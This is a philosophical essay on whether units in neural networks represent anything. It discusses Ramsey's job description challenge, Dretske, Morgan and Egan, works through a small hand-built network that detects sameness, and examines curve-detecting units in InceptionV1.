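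The hidden units responded best to bars and edges at particular angles, much like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. A physiologist who found such a unit in a cat would probably have called it an edge detector, but the network used its hidden units to recover curvature. The units developed their preference for bars during training because it helped with that task, without anyone having designed it.

The toy unit ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how this is possible. Suppose its inputs are brightness readings from 0 to 1. At a sharp edge between white and black, the unit outputs its maximum, 1, so anyone judging it by its strongest response would call it an edge detector. On a gently shaded ball, neighbouring readings might be 0.55 and 0.50, giving an output of 0.05. If most of the picture is shading, the unit mostly outputs small numbers like this, and later units may depend on them far more than on the occasional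 1.

Lehky and Sejnowski conclude that a unit's function depends on its projective field as well as its receptive field. The projective field consists of the later units it affects and the weights on those connections, so two units could respond to exactly the same things and still have different functions.

The network does not show that the cat's cells recover curvature. Churchland and Sejnowski say that experimenters would have to test this with images of curved surfaces, and that the cells might instead help with some other property, such as texture. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, mentions another possibility, popular in computational neuroscience, that such cells signal the difference between what the brain predicted and what arrives from the eye. On the weakest definition of representation, the cells could represent several of these things at once. We can use theories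 that consider the consumer to choose between them, but only once we know what the consumer does.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing networks like these. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he recalls asking how the hidden units functioned as representations and often getting a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He came to think that the units were doing something other than representing.

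The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, sets out what Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says that part of a system is a representation should explain what it does in the system that makes it one. Suppose a biologist says that a structure in the body is a pump, and that it works by absorbing a chemical. We would object that a pump moves material from one place to another, and that this structure sounds more like a sponge. Ramsey thinks scientists make a similar mistake when they say that a cell represents edges and explain only that edges make it fire.

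Most of the philosophers who argued about the frog were asking a different question, about what gives a state its content. A compass needle can show where north is because its position depends on magnetic north. But the compass is a representation because people use it to find their way, and someone could understand how the needle depends on north without knowing about that use. Nobody reads the states inside a brain or a network as people read a compass, so an answer to the challenge has to describe a use that doesn't require a reader inside the system.

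An account of representation also has to avoid counting almost anything as a representation. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour depends on Y when it takes X as input. Ramsey points out that how he digests a cold beer depends on what else he has eaten. By Newell's definition, the beer would then designate that other food, which it doesn't.

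Scientists might reply that "representation" is a technical term they can define as they like. Ramsey imagines a representational theory of disease in which the "representations" turn out to be ordinary viruses and bacteria. The theory could be good, but the word would add nothing to it. The word could also mislead people, because we expect that representations can be wrong, and there would be no point in asking whether a virus was mistaken.

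Ramsey's best-known example of something that fails the challenge is the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger makes the pin strike the cartridge, so the position of the pin reliably depends on the trigger. Facchin states this as a probability. One state, V, indicates another, T, if

P(T | V) > P(T),

which means that finding V makes T more likely than it was before. If the pin is touching the cartridge, it is more likely that someone has pulled the trigger. Gun designers include the pin because of this relation, since it lets people control when the gun fires. Yet nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger.

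ReLU(x1 − x2) passes the same test. If the four pairs of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the first input is on half the time, but it is always on when the output is 1. Ramsey calls states like this receptors, and holds that hidden units and feature-detecting neurons are really "relay circuits or causal mediators". Morgan gives the example of an automatic tap, where an infrared sensor turns on the water when hands come near, doing the job of the handle on an ordinary tap. We could say that the sensor recognises hands, but we don't need to say so to explain why the water comes on.

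The firing pin is a persuasive example, partly because it is so simple. If a dropped gun goes off, the pin has moved without anyone pulling the trigger, but calling this a false report by the pin would explain nothing about the accident. A hidden unit in the shape network combines many inputs and affects many later units. That makes it a more complicated relay, but complexity alone wouldn't make it a representation. Anyone who thinks it is one needs to find something that hidden units do and firing pins don't.

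### Dretske's defence from learning

On Fred Dretske's account, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and an animal's own learning can give a state that function. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, quotes Dretske's example of Buster, an animal that can see nearby Os. Some state in Buster's brain therefore already occurs when an O is present. Os are dangerous, and Buster quickly learns to avoid them, so learning connects this state to the movements that take Buster away. The state leads to retreat and not to something else because it indicated Os. What the state indicates thus helps to explain what it does, and Ramsey agrees that a theory of representation should explain something of this kind.

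Back-propagation gives hidden units their influence in a similar way. In the simplest case, an output unit just adds up its weighted inputs. If a hidden unit's activity is h, the correct output is t and the actual output is o, the weight between the two units changes by

Δv = η(t − o)h,

where η is a small positive constant. If the hidden unit tends to be active when the output is too low, the weight rises, and if it tends to be active when the output is too high, the weight falls. The unit's effect on the output therefore depends on what its activity went along with during training.

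The network differs from Buster in two ways. First, Buster's sign indicated Os before learning put it to use, whereas training also changes a hidden unit's incoming weights, and so shapes what the unit indicates. This doesn't seem to weaken Dretske's argument, because what the unit has come to indicate is still the reason training keeps its connections. Second, engineers supply the network's correct answers, while Buster learns from real danger, so someone might object that the hidden unit's function comes from the engineers and isn't its own. If we set that worry aside, Dretske's account would allow a trained hidden unit to represent something, but not a unit with random weights.

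Facchin notes that philosophers usually accept that deliberate design can confer functions, as learning and natural selection can. If design counts, the firing pin has the function of indicating the trigger's position. Dretske could insist that the function come from learning, but Ramsey has an objection that applies to learning too.

The objection is that a system can use a state because the state responds reliably to something, without using it as a representation. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will cover a bench in the afternoon. The planter takes advantage of the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but only to keep cool. The shadow would represent something only if someone used it to tell the time. Ramsey thinks that Dretske's magnetic bacteria are like the planter, because no part of a bacterium uses its magnets to discover anything about oxygen.

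On Salay's reading, Ramsey's deeper complaint is that Dretske treats information as something that can have effects of its own. When water dissolves salt, an observer can learn from the salt that a liquid is present, but the salt would dissolve even if no one learned this. Similarly, the causal connection between Os and Buster's internal sign may be enough to explain what Buster learns.

Morgan replies that the tree example shows less than Ramsey needs. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. The flies might also use these neurons to find out where the heat is, just as someone who checks a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella also learns whether rain is likely. Ramsey has therefore shown at most that Dretske's conditions don't guarantee representation. That seems right, but a defender of representation still has to show that the neurons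 inform the fly, because we can explain why it turns away without saying that anything informed it.

Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that nothing could justify calling a neuron a detector. Whether an atom is hydrogen depends on the atom alone, but an ant is a worker only because of its role in a colony. Salay thinks being a detector is like being a worker. An ant in a colony really is a worker, though, so the comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that a neuron can't be a detector on its own.

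### Receptors in organisms

*Representation Re-construed* tries to save the ordinary scientific usage by adding a condition. A state represents something if that thing reliably causes the state and the state belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. An "organism" is anything we see as having goals and behaving in ways that promote them, provided we also believe it has mechanisms that produce this behaviour. Frogs easily qualify. Guns don't, because we don't normally see them as having goals of their own, so the firing pin represents nothing. Herbert, a robot that wandered around an MIT laboratory collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. People will accept that Herbert's sensors represent cans to the extent that they take its goals seriously.

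By this standard, a hidden unit in a network that steered a robot like Herbert could represent an obstacle. The shape network only computed curvatures from pictures and had no real goals or behaviour, so its hidden units would represent nothing, except perhaps by analogy with the animal brain cells they modelled.

This explains how scientists talk better than it answers Ramsey. Suppose we put the gun in a robot sentry that we readily see as having goals. The pin is now part of a mechanism that produces the robot's behaviour, and the trigger still reliably moves it, so the pin would represent the trigger. But the pin works just as it did before. The essay accepts that its conditions admit some of what Ramsey calls causal relays. It also aims to explain when scientists ascribe representations, rather than what makes something a representation. As with McCarthy's thermostat, whether we apply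 the word "representation" depends partly on how we look at the system.

### Are maps any different?

Ramsey does think that some internal states, those that work like maps, meet the challenge. He compares two driverless toy cars on an S-shaped road. In one, a rod that is pushed inwards turns the steering wheel the opposite way. In the other, a rudder turns the wheels as it follows an S-shaped groove inside the moving car. Both mechanisms can steer a car round the bends. Ramsey regards the rod as a mere relay, but he thinks the groove stands in for the road, even though nobody has to look at it, because it can guide the car only by having the same shape as the road.

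A hidden unit seems more like the rod than the groove, but Morgan argues that there is no real difference between the two. Something is map-like because it preserves relations. If one town is north of another, its dot on the map is above the other's. Mathematicians call a mapping φ that preserves relations a homomorphism. Whenever a stands in some relation to b, φ(a) stands in a corresponding relation to φ(b). A homomorphism can lose detail, because it may map several things to the same thing.

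The metal strip in a thermostat preserves relations in this sense, because hotter rooms make it longer. So does our toy unit. If one difference in brightness, d, is at least as great as another, d′, then

max(0, d) ≥ max(0, d′).

The outputs preserve the order of the differences, though every negative difference gives an output of 0. Even a detector with only two states preserves a very simple order.

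Preserving relations is not enough, since almost anything resembles almost anything else in some abstract way. Morgan therefore adopts two further conditions from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, that the thing represented must causally influence the map and that the map must guide behaviour towards it. Dretske requires much the same of a detector. The daily clock in an animal's body, which daylight keeps in step with the earth's rotation, qualifies under both accounts. A Somalian cavefish that has evolved in darkness for millions of years has a clock with a 47-hour period, which fails both tests because it tracks nothing outside the fish. Morgan concludes that every detector in Dretske's sense is a map in Gallistel's, and vice versa.

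On Morgan's view, an artificial unit can represent something if it helps a larger system deal with that thing. The firing pin arguably still fails, because a gun doesn't deal with its trigger as a frog deals with flies. But plants have daily clocks, so by this standard they would have representations too. Morgan accepts this and says neither theory has identified anything distinctively mental. Memory and imagination need models that work in the absence of what they model, as when someone on holiday in Rome counts the windows of their New York apartment. A hidden unit in a purely feedforward network can't do this, because it responds only to the present input.

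Facchin also thinks that either maps and detectors both represent or neither does, but he concludes that neither does. Under a stricter definition by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, a map must resemble its target, guide action through that resemblance and be usable without contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect the map's errors. Facchin describes a smoke alarm with a part that meets all four conditions. Some fires leave heavy toxic fumes near the floor, where a ceiling detector can't sense them. A capacitor in the alarm charges while the fire burns, then keeps the alarm ringing as it runs down. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes without contact with them. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip switch the alarm off if the temperature suggests there was no fire. Facchin still considers the capacitor only a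 battery that keeps the alarm ringing, not a representation of the fumes.

It is doubtful that detectors meet the second of Gładziejewski's conditions. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski pointed out that a thermostat would work just as well if the length of its strip changed in a jumbled order as the room got hotter, as long as each length triggered the right action. The thermostat therefore doesn't depend on the resemblance between length and temperature. Facchin answers that the strip's states must at least occur in the right order in time. This is true, but it means little more than that the strip must be in the right state at each moment. A road map is useful in a further way, because we can use it to measure the distance between two towns, which no single dot on the map shows.

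Artificial units differ on this test. If someone swapped the 0 and 1 of a threshold unit, reversing the sign of one weight and adjusting the bias in a later unit could compensate, so the order of the two outputs doesn't matter. A ReLU unit has graded outputs, which all pass through the same weight to a given later unit. An output of 0.2 contributes twice as much as an output of 0.1, and if someone jumbled the outputs, no new weight could restore their original contributions. The network therefore uses the relations among a ReLU unit's outputs, but they form only a scale, like the one on a fuel gauge.

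Perhaps, then, detectors and maps differ only in degree. Morgan agrees, but denies that this difference affects whether they represent. An oil warning light has two states and a fuel gauge has many, yet both are measuring instruments. Ramsey objects that without a driver to inform, an oil light is just another link in a chain of causes. But the same is true of a fuel gauge. If a rich enough structure can represent without a driver, Ramsey needs to explain why a simple one can't, and the groove in the toy car is itself very simple.

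A whole hidden layer is more plausibly a map than any of its units. Morgan reports that several of Ramsey's critics make this argument about trained networks, in which distances between patterns of activity reflect similarities between the things the network classifies. In NETtalk, for example, the patterns for "p" and "b" are close together. These distances also affect the network's output. If a and b are two patterns in the hidden layer and v is the list of weights to an output unit, the difference in that unit's total is v·(a − b), which is small when the patterns are close. Similar sounds therefore tend to produce similar outputs, even in words the network was not trained on. On this view, a pattern across 80 units would represent a sound, and a single unit would supply one coordinate of that pattern.

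## A small network that detects sameness

Checking whether several units together represent something is easiest in a network small enough to run by hand. The toy unit ReLU(x1 − x2) comes from such a network, which Geiger, Harding and Icard designed for a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task is to look at two pairs of things and decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds and two smiling faces, or if both pairs differ, as with a diamond and a square, and a smile and a frown. If only one pair matches, the answer is no.

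David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do it with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not succeeded. Some researchers argued that the task requires a system that works with symbols, and that neural networks wouldn't generalise in the right way. The obvious symbolic method is to check whether the first pair match, check whether the second pair match, and then compare the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this method as a circuit with one variable for each step. If the network works in the same way, one or more of its units must carry out the second step.

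### Running the network

The first pair of inputs is x1 and x2, and the second is x3 and x4. The four units of the first hidden layer compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

At most one of h1 and h2 can be above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call this sum d1, and let d2 be h3 + h4. The second hidden layer has four units, which compute ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

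y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2)).

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. If each input is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible combinations, which fall into four kinds. The table gives an example of each kind.

| x1, x2, x3, x4 | Which pairs match | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Total before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | both | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | first only | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
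| 0, 1, 1, 1 | second only | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | neither | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.98 | yes |

The paper's list of weights shows 0.99 without a minus sign, but this must be a slip. With positive weights, the last total in the table would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no whenever both pairs differ. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes an earlier, larger version of the network with a formula that subtracts both terms. The weights can't be exactly −1 either, because |d1 − d2| is never greater than d1 + d2, so the network would always answer yes.

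For inputs of 0 and 1, |d1 − d2| would be enough by itself. Subtracting the extra term matters for values in between. Suppose the first pair is 0.9 and 0.1 and the second is 0.6 and 0.4. The values in the first pair differ by 0.8 and those in the second by 0.2, so |d1 − d2| is 0.6. Subtracting 0.99 × (0.8 + 0.2) brings the total below zero, and the network correctly outputs yes.

### One unit or two

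In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether a state of a system represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Here, the property is whether x3 and x4 are the same.

Take h3 on its own first. If all inputs are equally likely, x3 and x4 match half the time, so it takes one bit to settle whether they do. When h3 is 1, they certainly differ. When it is 0, which happens three-quarters of the time, they match in two cases out of three, and 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain. The unit's information about sameness is therefore

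1 − ¾ × 0.918 ≈ 0.31 bits.

The unit h4 also carries 0.31 bits. Together, the two units carry the full bit, more than the sum of their separate amounts, because a 0 from one unit does not establish a match between the inputs unless the other unit is also at 0.

h3 is excited when the third input is on and the fourth is off, so it would usually be labelled a detector of that order. But h3 and h4 have identical weights to every unit in the next layer, so that layer responds only to their sum. The network therefore can't distinguish 1, 0 from 0, 1, and never uses the information about order. In Lehky and Sejnowski's terms, h3 and h4 have different receptive fields but the same projective field.

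We can test use more precisely with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, replace part of its activity with the activity another input produces, and check whether the answer is the one the three-step circuit predicts. It always is when we replace h3 and h4 together, but only in 11 of 16 cases when we replace h3 alone. For example, suppose the second pair is 0, 1, so h4 is 1, and we replace h3 with a 0 from an input whose second pair matches. The circuit predicts the answer for a matching second pair, but h4 is still 1, so the network responds as if the pair differs.

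In the third test, we set all four inputs to 1. Every hidden unit is then 0 and the answer is yes. If we force h3 to 1, the output rises to 0.01 and the answer becomes no, as if the second pair differed. The states of h3 and h4 are now 1 and 0, which normally happens only when x3 and x4 differ.

The unit h3 therefore passes all three tests to some extent, but it is an odd representation of sameness. If a 0 meant that the inputs match, it would be wrong a quarter of the time, although the network's output would still be correct in those cases because h4 would be on. Taking h3 and h4 together avoids this problem, since their three normal states are (0, 0) for a match and (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that h3 and h4 together represent whether the second pair of inputs are the same, as long as we can already say what the network's inputs and output represent.

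That last condition assumes a lot. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also goes beyond Harding's test of use, by requiring a system to be sensitive to what a state is about and not merely to the state's position in some formal space. The next layer of this network responds only to the number h3 + h4, so it seems to fail this requirement. But a nerve cell also responds only to the signals that reach it. If sensitivity to content requires more than responding to a state that has the right causes and effects, it is hard to see how any brain cell could have it.

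### Errors with and without an experimenter

An error that an experimenter produces is weak evidence that a state can misrepresent. Ramsey's firing pin passes the tests of information and use. If someone pushes it forward by hand, the gun fires as if someone had pulled the trigger. If such errors were enough to pass the third test, the firing pin would pass all three, and the tests would not meet Ramsey's challenge.

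Forcing h3 to 1 does show how the rest of the network treats that state, but only if the state can occur normally. Geiger, Harding and Icard's rule that the second pair matches whenever h3 and h4 are equal works only for states that inputs can produce, so they test only those states. If we force both units to 1, which no input can do, the network responds as if the pair didn't match. Within the range of states that inputs can produce, intervening shows what content a state would have if it had any. But if a state occurs wrongly only when somebody interferes with it, the possibility of error doesn't explain anything about how the system normally behaves.

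The network also makes errors without any interference. Let the first pair be 1 and 0 and the second 0.501 and 0.5. Both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes, but

|1 − 0.001| − 0.99(1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.008,

and the network answers no. It treats the tiny second difference as if it were no difference at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a case of this kind, in which inputs that are not the same put the rest of a network into the state it is normally in when they are. They think it natural to say that the network misrepresents the inputs as the same, and that this helps to explain its wrong answer.

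But under another description, the network never makes a mistake. It outputs yes exactly when the smaller of the two differences is at least 1/199 of the larger, or when both are zero. Here the second difference is 1/1,000 of the first, so by this rule no is the correct output.

To find an error, then, we have to prefer a description that fits the network slightly less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for doing so. The larger system might treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler description might give better predictions about new cases. The first reason doesn't apply to this network, because nothing in it responds to mistakes. The rule about sameness is simpler, but the main reason to count the answer as wrong is that the network's designers meant it to detect sameness. The network's capacity for error therefore comes from them, just as a printed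 word's meaning comes from the people who use it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation need not be one of the tests. On Harding's account, representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but neither can do this alone. In the sameness network, for example, when all inputs are 1, forcing h1 and h3 to 1 makes the network treat both pairs as different. It then answers yes, which is correct, even though both states are wrong. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that every state behind it was accurate. But the example doesn't show that a state could represent something it could never misrepresent.

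### When no unit has the job

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights so that two units would have an easily recognisable job. Units in trained networks seldom have one. Training rewards correct outputs but usually doesn't reward confining each variable to one unit, so the same unit often contributes to several variables.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain how such a variable can still be there, using a network that decides whether two inputs are both on. Its two hidden units compute

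u = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2, v = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2,

and the answer is yes if u + v is greater than 1.8. The total is 1.88 when both inputs are on and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. But neither hidden unit corresponds to either input. Suppose x1 is off and x2 is on, and we replace u with the value it has when both are on, which is 0.60. If u stood for the first input, the answer should become yes. The total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it remains no.

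The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If we plot u and v as a point on a plane, the network has simply rotated the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees. Rotating it back recovers the inputs:

x1 = 0.94u + 0.34v, x2 = −0.34u + 0.94v.

If we replace the value of 0.94u + 0.34v, leave the other combination alone and rotate the result forward again, the network's answer changes to yes, as it should. The first input was already present in the layer's activity, along a direction that doesn't line up with either unit. In a layer like this, the next set of weights can undo any rotation, so nothing in training favors the direction of a single unit. ReLU complicates this because it acts on each unit separately, but it doesn't force training to give each variable its own unit.

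The team then trained networks on the sameness task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the networks answered perfectly for objects that were not in the training data. The researchers searched automatically for rotated directions in the hidden layers that behaved like the variables of the three-step circuit. They scored each set of directions by the share of interchange interventions that had the effect expected from the circuit. Chance is about 0.50, since the answer is only yes or no. In the first hidden layer, the best rotated directions scored 1.00. The researchers also tried many groupings of whole units, and the best scored 0.60. The unrotated units closest to the learned directions scored 0.73.

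A high score might still be misleading if the directions recorded only which objects were present and later units computed whether they matched. The researchers therefore tried to split the directions for the first pair's sameness into parts that identified the objects. These parts scored only about 0.51, so the network seems to have encoded the relation itself. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, some directions seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But those directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so they stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

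The search can also overstate what a network has learned. When the researchers ran it on untrained networks with random weights, it achieved nothing in small ones. But its score rose when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input, even though the network still performed at chance. With so many random connections, the search could find some that raised its score.

The problem becomes much worse if we allow any reversible redescription of a network's activity, not just rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, every network that solves a task then counts as running every algorithm that solves it. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows how this could happen. One of its two hidden elements computes whether the first pair match, but the output doesn't depend on it. The other computes the final answer directly from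 all four inputs, and the output copies it. The second pair match exactly when the two elements agree, so we can define a variable for the second pair's sameness, although no part of the circuit checks that pair separately.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a circuit implements the three-step method in a minimal sense, because an experimenter could control it by making the right complicated changes. They deny that this makes the method a good explanation of what the circuit does. A good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. A child who really compares relations, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to do the task with arrows too. The arrows would then have to affect whatever state already stands for sameness, which is more likely if the system's own processes respond to that state than if it exists only in our redescription.

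### Regions of activity

Nicholas Shea had connected representation with new inputs long before, in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). He proposed that the vehicles of representation in a trained hidden layer are regions of its activity space rather than its units. These regions are clusters of nearby points, like those that researchers found in NETtalk's 80-dimensional space. Because nearby points have similar effects, a network can handle a new input correctly if the input's point falls into the right cluster. For Shea, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its inputs share.

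On this view, whether the network has made an error doesn't depend on an experimenter. A new input may fall into a cluster without having the property that the other inputs in it share, and the network will then probably classify it wrongly. The proposal also explains how two networks can represent the same thing with quite different weights, since both may sort their inputs into similar clusters.

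In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea applies this to NETtalk. Before training, its hidden units carried information but represented nothing. After training, the clusters for vowels and consonants were representations, because the network used them to choose sounds. Single units can help explain how these representations developed without being representations themselves. Shea therefore rejects the common assumption that a pattern of activity gets its content by combining the contents of its units.

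The toy network doesn't fit this proposal neatly. If h3 and h4 are the two dimensions of a plane, a matching pair gives the point (0, 0), and a differing pair gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). The two points for "different" are about 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from the point for "same". If clusters consist of neighbouring points, the first hidden layer has no single cluster for "different". One appears only in the second layer, where the unit that computes d2 gives 1 for both. A line on the plane could still separate the matching point from the two differing points, and the differing side may count as a region, since the next layer treats both of its points alike. But the region would then be defined by how later units treat its points, and they can treat points alike even when the points aren't close together.

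### Faces, notes and numbers

Nothing described so far determines what the network compares. Its inputs might be 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one, or 1 for a high note and 0 for a low one, and the weights and every step of the calculation would be the same. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network can also be described as checking whether an even number of inputs are 1, since this gives the same answer in all 16 cases.

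Egan's distinction between a mechanism's mathematical content and its cognitive, or worldly, content applies here. *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a filter measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. The filter would compute the same mathematical function in an environment where light behaved quite differently. Egan makes a similar point about a theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where both the ship and a buried treasure lie from the home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. The mathematical description applies to both because it leaves out what the numbers represent.

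In *precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan uses the term "ecological component" for the facts about normal surroundings that a theory needs besides the mathematics. For the faces, these would include the fact that a smile normally sets an input to 1. Saying that h3 and h4 represent whether two faces have the same expression is then only a gloss. The gloss helps us sort the network's runs into correct ones and mistakes, but the states are accurate or mistaken only relative to it.

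According to BJPS Review of Books' *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), realists take talk of representation literally. They can accept that the weights don't determine whether the network compares faces or notes, because on most theories content also depends on causes, uses or history. Two identical thermometers register different temperatures if one is in an oven and the other in a freezer, however anyone interprets them. In the same way, a network attached to a camera and trained on faces differs from a copy attached to a microphone, even if nobody describes either. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science, content is part of the theory itself and more than a gloss.

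Egan can put all these differences into the ecological component, so the realist needs to show that something remains unexplained. The best candidate is success with new cases. A child who can do the task with faces, notes and arrows uses different sensory signals for each, but succeeds each time by detecting sameness. A list of separate correlations would leave out what these successes have in common. This is a good argument about a child, but it doesn't help much with the handmade network, which can't turn a new kind of object into suitable inputs by itself.

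The mathematical description also depends on interpretation. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage when its two inputs match and a low voltage when they differ. The gate computes sameness if high stands for 1, but difference if high stands for 0. *Troubles with mathematical contents* objects that Egan's mathematical contents fail requirements that philosophers place on every theory of content. Egan regards worldly content as a gloss. Shagrir points out in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* that if this content helped to determine which computation a system performs, the computation would be partly a gloss too, which Egan denies.

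Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find a related tension between Egan's realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content. Egan can answer this for the toy network, because the next layer responds only to h3 + h4, so the weights themselves join the two units into one vehicle, whatever we take it to represent. In the trained networks, the researchers found the vehicles by searching for directions that behaved as a variable for sameness should. Egan could reply that the directions existed before anyone looked for them, but a layer's activity has infinitely many directions, and the researchers picked these out by their connection with sameness.

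## Units in image-recognition networks: a curve detector and a unit with two meanings

The inputs of the sameness network could stand for faces or for notes, because nobody had connected the network to anything. An image-recognition network takes in photographs, so we can at least ask which things in the world its units respond to. Google researchers introduced one such network, InceptionV1, in 2014. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are breeds of dog. Researchers at OpenAI spent months examining just ten of its units.

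### Evidence that the units respond to curves

The ten units belong to an early layer, 3b. Each applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of outputs, one for each position. The units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves.

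Four kinds of evidence concern the units' responses. When the researchers adjusted a picture step by step to raise a unit's output, the result was reliably a picture of curves. The photographs that excited a unit most contained curves at its preferred orientation. The units also responded to curves that the researchers drew, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit's response faded and the unit tuned to the next orientation responded more. The rest of the evidence comes from the weights leading into the units, the weights leading out of them, and a copy of the units that the researchers wrote by hand.

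In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked most closely at one unit, 3b:379, which fires in 11 per cent of cases. Without seeing the unit's outputs, Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and images with no curve. Curves produced the strongest outputs. But strong outputs are very rare, and Cammarata had found no curve in many of the images that made the unit fire weakly.

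To judge how much the weak firing matters, the researchers multiplied each output by how often it occurs. For example, an output of 600 that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds 0.6 to a unit's average, as does an output of 6 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling mistakes. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that afterimages made faint ones hard to judge. When the team traced which earlier units had caused the firing, they found subtle curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images.

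On this interpretation, the unit misfires when it responds to an image with no curve. But we could also say, as Lettvin and colleagues did of the frog's nerve fibres, that the unit measures how much of some quality an image has. A weak output for a slightly bent edge would then be accurate. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the unit's output by several standard deviations, which counts against this second interpretation. It is hard to name a quality that differs so much between two curves that look almost the same, so it seems more natural to say that the unit detects curves, sometimes badly.

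Labelling a unit can also take judgement. A unit in the next layer, 4a:406, seemed to respond to upward-facing curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so the researchers decided to call it a detector of tilted circles instead.

### How the weights build a curve

Training never rewarded InceptionV1 for detecting curves, only for choosing the right category for a photograph. The weights show how the curve units work all the same. Units in the first layers respond to short edges at particular angles. Later units combine these into lines and small curves, and the units in 3b combine those into larger curves. If e_k(p) is the output of earlier unit k at position p, then, leaving out one intermediate step, a curve unit computes

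y = ReLU(Σ w_k(p) e_k(p) + b),

where the sum covers every earlier unit and every position in a small grid. A weight is positive if p lies on the arc that the curve unit prefers and the earlier unit's orientation matches the arc's direction there. It is negative if the earlier unit prefers the opposite orientation. A curve of the right shape therefore contributes many positive terms, and a curve facing the other way contributes negative ones. A straight edge matches the arc only around one point, which is why it excites the unit only a little.

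The weights leading out of the curve units go mainly to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, all of which involve curves. The hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network, by contrast, responded best to bars and edges but helped to recover the curvature of surfaces. The images that excite the curve units and the next layer's use of their outputs both support calling them curve detectors. They therefore meet the strictest of Baker and colleagues' three levels better than most artificial units do.

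To check that they had understood the weights, the researchers wrote their own. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate network that they built from scratch, for which Chris Olah did the original work. Rohin Shah, who summarised the research in an AI alignment newsletter, reports that the new network has around 50,000 parameters, which its author set without looking at the original network. The job was smaller than that number suggests because the ten curve units are roughly rotated versions of one another, as are many of the units that feed into them. Anyone who understands one can therefore work out the others.

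The researchers showed both networks the same drawn curves. The hand-written units responded much as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and orientations, but Shah notes that the hand-written units were not robust to colours and textures. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) argues from the match that the researchers had correctly identified the parts of the mechanism and how they fit together. That seems right for plain curves, but the researchers were comparing responses, so we can't tell from the result how well InceptionV1 would sort photographs if the copies replaced its own units.

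### Swampman and the hand-written unit

For plain curves, the trained units and their copies compute nearly the same function. But the trained units have their weights because those weights helped to classify photographs, while the copies have theirs because a person worked out how to detect curves. On teleosemantic theories, that difference could affect what the units represent.

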